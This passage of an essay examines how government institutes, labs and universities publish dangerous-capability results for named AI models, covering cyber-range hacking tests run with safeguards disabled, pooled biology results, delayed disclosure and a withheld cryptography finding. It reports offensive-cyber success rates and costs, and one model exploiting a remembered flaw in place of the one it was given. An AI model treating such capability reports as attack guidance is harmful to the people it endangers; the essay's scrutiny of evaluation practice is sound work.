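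Since the start of 2025, AISI has published four posts on the hacking abilities of named models, or five with the report on Zero Energy in December, and none on their biological abilities. Its two 2024 posts on named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, covered both fields. The gap between the two fields might have been wider if AISI hadn't paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident in July. AISI was ready to resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

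AISI tests models in biology but pools the results across models. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work with more than 30 AI systems. AISI asked models more than 280 open-ended biology questions. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on these questions. The best models first beat the experts in 2024 and by 2025 were up to 60% better. In another study, AISI asked people without scientific training to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with those who used only the internet.

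AISI's findings are important and include a human baseline, which many reports lack. But AISI says it didn't intend to compare particular models or developers. Readers learn that an AI model answers these questions better than a biologist, but not who developed it or how well its safeguards work.

AISI doesn't name the models in its biology results, and danger can't fully explain why. A score doesn't tell anyone how to cause harm, and OpenAI and SecureBio both publish biology scores for named models. AISI may have used classified material in its tests, or promised the companies confidentiality. Hacking results are also more useful to the public, because a business that hears about them can update its software. AISI ended its report on Claude Mythos Preview with advice of this kind. It is less clear what a business or a household should do after learning that a chatbot is good at virology.

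AISI also publishes some results months after it gets them. In February 2026 it estimated internally that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. It published the new figure in May, by which time Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends. In July AISI cited internal tests from 2025 in a post on open-weight models. It found that the gap between open-weight models and the best closed models had narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten for most of 2025. Publishing both findings sooner could have helped companies decide how quickly to strengthen their defences.

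### The Zero Energy report

AISI's report of 1 December 2026 on OpenAI's models is much closer to the ideal. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the main figures. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. It ran GPT-6.2 Astra without the model's cyber safeguards between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it.

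| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of the 11 that finished | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to "hold for a lot longer". AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, so readers no longer have to rely only on the company for that rating. AISI also disclosed that a setup error had given the models more access at the start than it had intended.

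The report came out two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, too late to influence the launch, at least publicly. It also covers only OpenAI. AISI expects to test other labs' models, but until it does, nobody can tell from these results whether OpenAI's models are unusually dangerous or whether Anthropic's and Google's could do the same.

### Are rivals' models reported more freely?

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download the model shortly afterwards, so people could read about its hacking ability before they got a copy.

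CAISI (2026) reports a test in which Kimi K3 attacked The Last Ones, a simulated company network that is easier than Zero Energy. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished in one attempt out of ten. The best American models reached step 28.5 on average. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the best American models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

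The text of CAISI's assessment names two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, but refers to the American models only as the most capable US models. It criticizes Kimi K3's safeguards but not the American models' safeguards, because the testers had switched those off. This was a fair way to compare what the models could do, but it meant that the only company whose safeguards were criticized was Chinese.

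CAISI's other reports on named models since 2025 are also about Chinese models. NIST describes one of them, an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model. So CAISI reports on Chinese models more freely than American ones. Politics could explain this, but so could CAISI's reliance on American companies for access.

AISI is a useful comparison because Britain has fewer AI companies of its own to protect. It has named models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as Chinese models. It had already reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, so leaving names out of the joint assessment concealed less than it seemed to. AISI names American models when it publishes alone, which suggests that the names were left out because of the American side or its agreements with the companies.

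However, none of the 97 titles and summaries on AISI's list mentions a Gemini model, although AISI had early access to Gemini 3 and announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025. DeepMind is based in London, which makes it the closest thing Britain has to a national champion in AI. The omission is consistent with AISI being more careful with a local company, but it may be innocent. AISI could have given its results to Google for use in Google's own reports, or named Gemini only in the body of a post.

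### Tests by state-funded researchers

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed Chinese research institute, published the kind of comparison that AISI and CAISI avoid. It tested named Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, and self-replication. It sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, and no model reached a red zone. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for most models in biology and chemistry.

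The laboratory published biological risk ratings for named products, including Chinese ones, which AISI hasn't done since 2024. It also develops its own models, so strict tests could harm its interests, and it set the boundaries between the zones itself. Even so, the report is evidence against the idea that a state-backed lab will report risks only in foreign models.

University researchers can name any model they can get access to. In 2024 Richard Fang, Daniel Kang and colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested whether several language models could exploit 15 real, recently disclosed software flaws. GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it had the official description of the flaw, but only 7% without it. The other models exploited none. The researchers told OpenAI before they published. OpenAI asked them not to release their prompts publicly, and they agreed to share them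 only on request.

OpenAI's request made the experiment harder to repeat, which the researchers may well have thought wise anyway, but they still disclosed the result, the model's name and the success rate. They used the public version of GPT-4, so they couldn't say what a version without safeguards would have done. A company or government lab can find that out much more easily.

Universities also write tests that others use. Carnegie Mellon developed ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws that CAISI and AISI used to test Kimi K3. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and OpenAI reports a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. A shared public test allows such comparisons, even if each lab runs it slightly differently.

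OpenAI thinks Astra's score on the public test may be too high because the model could have read about the flaws during training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it remembered from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a private version with newer flaws. This version measures ability better, but outsiders can't run it on other companies' models.

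### The cryptography statement

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. According to the joint statement from Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

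The statement omits almost all of the six facts that a useful evaluation needs. The companies don't name the models or the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They do say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

Everyone involved had a reason to keep quiet. The companies would not want to help criminals or draw attention to how powerful their unreleased models were. The government needed time to protect its networks, and intelligence agencies may also value a weakness that lets them read other countries' messages. Independent cryptographers would normally press for details, but even they would be reluctant to see a working method published online before people switched to safer systems.

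Coordinated disclosure is also harder for a weakness in encryption than for an ordinary software flaw. A company can often patch a program within 90 days, but replacing a form of encryption across the internet takes years. Switching doesn't protect old messages, since an attacker who recorded them can try to decrypt them later. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the change in their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027, and many organisations will surely take longer.

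The companies' best argument for saying something is that other labs could make the same discoveries. As Anthropic puts it, "American labs are not the only research labs." This is also a reason not to keep the details secret for long, because secrecy gives less protection if a rival can find the same weakness with its own model. For now, though, most users would gain little from knowing the names of the algorithms, because the advice would still be to move to the post-quantum standards as soon as possible.

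The companies met the standards for justified secrecy fairly well. They announced that a problem existed and told people who could do something about it. But they set no date for publishing more, and they didn't give the dates of discovery, so outsiders can't work out how long they and the government waited. They could have promised to release those dates once the most important systems had switched, which wouldn't have helped attackers.
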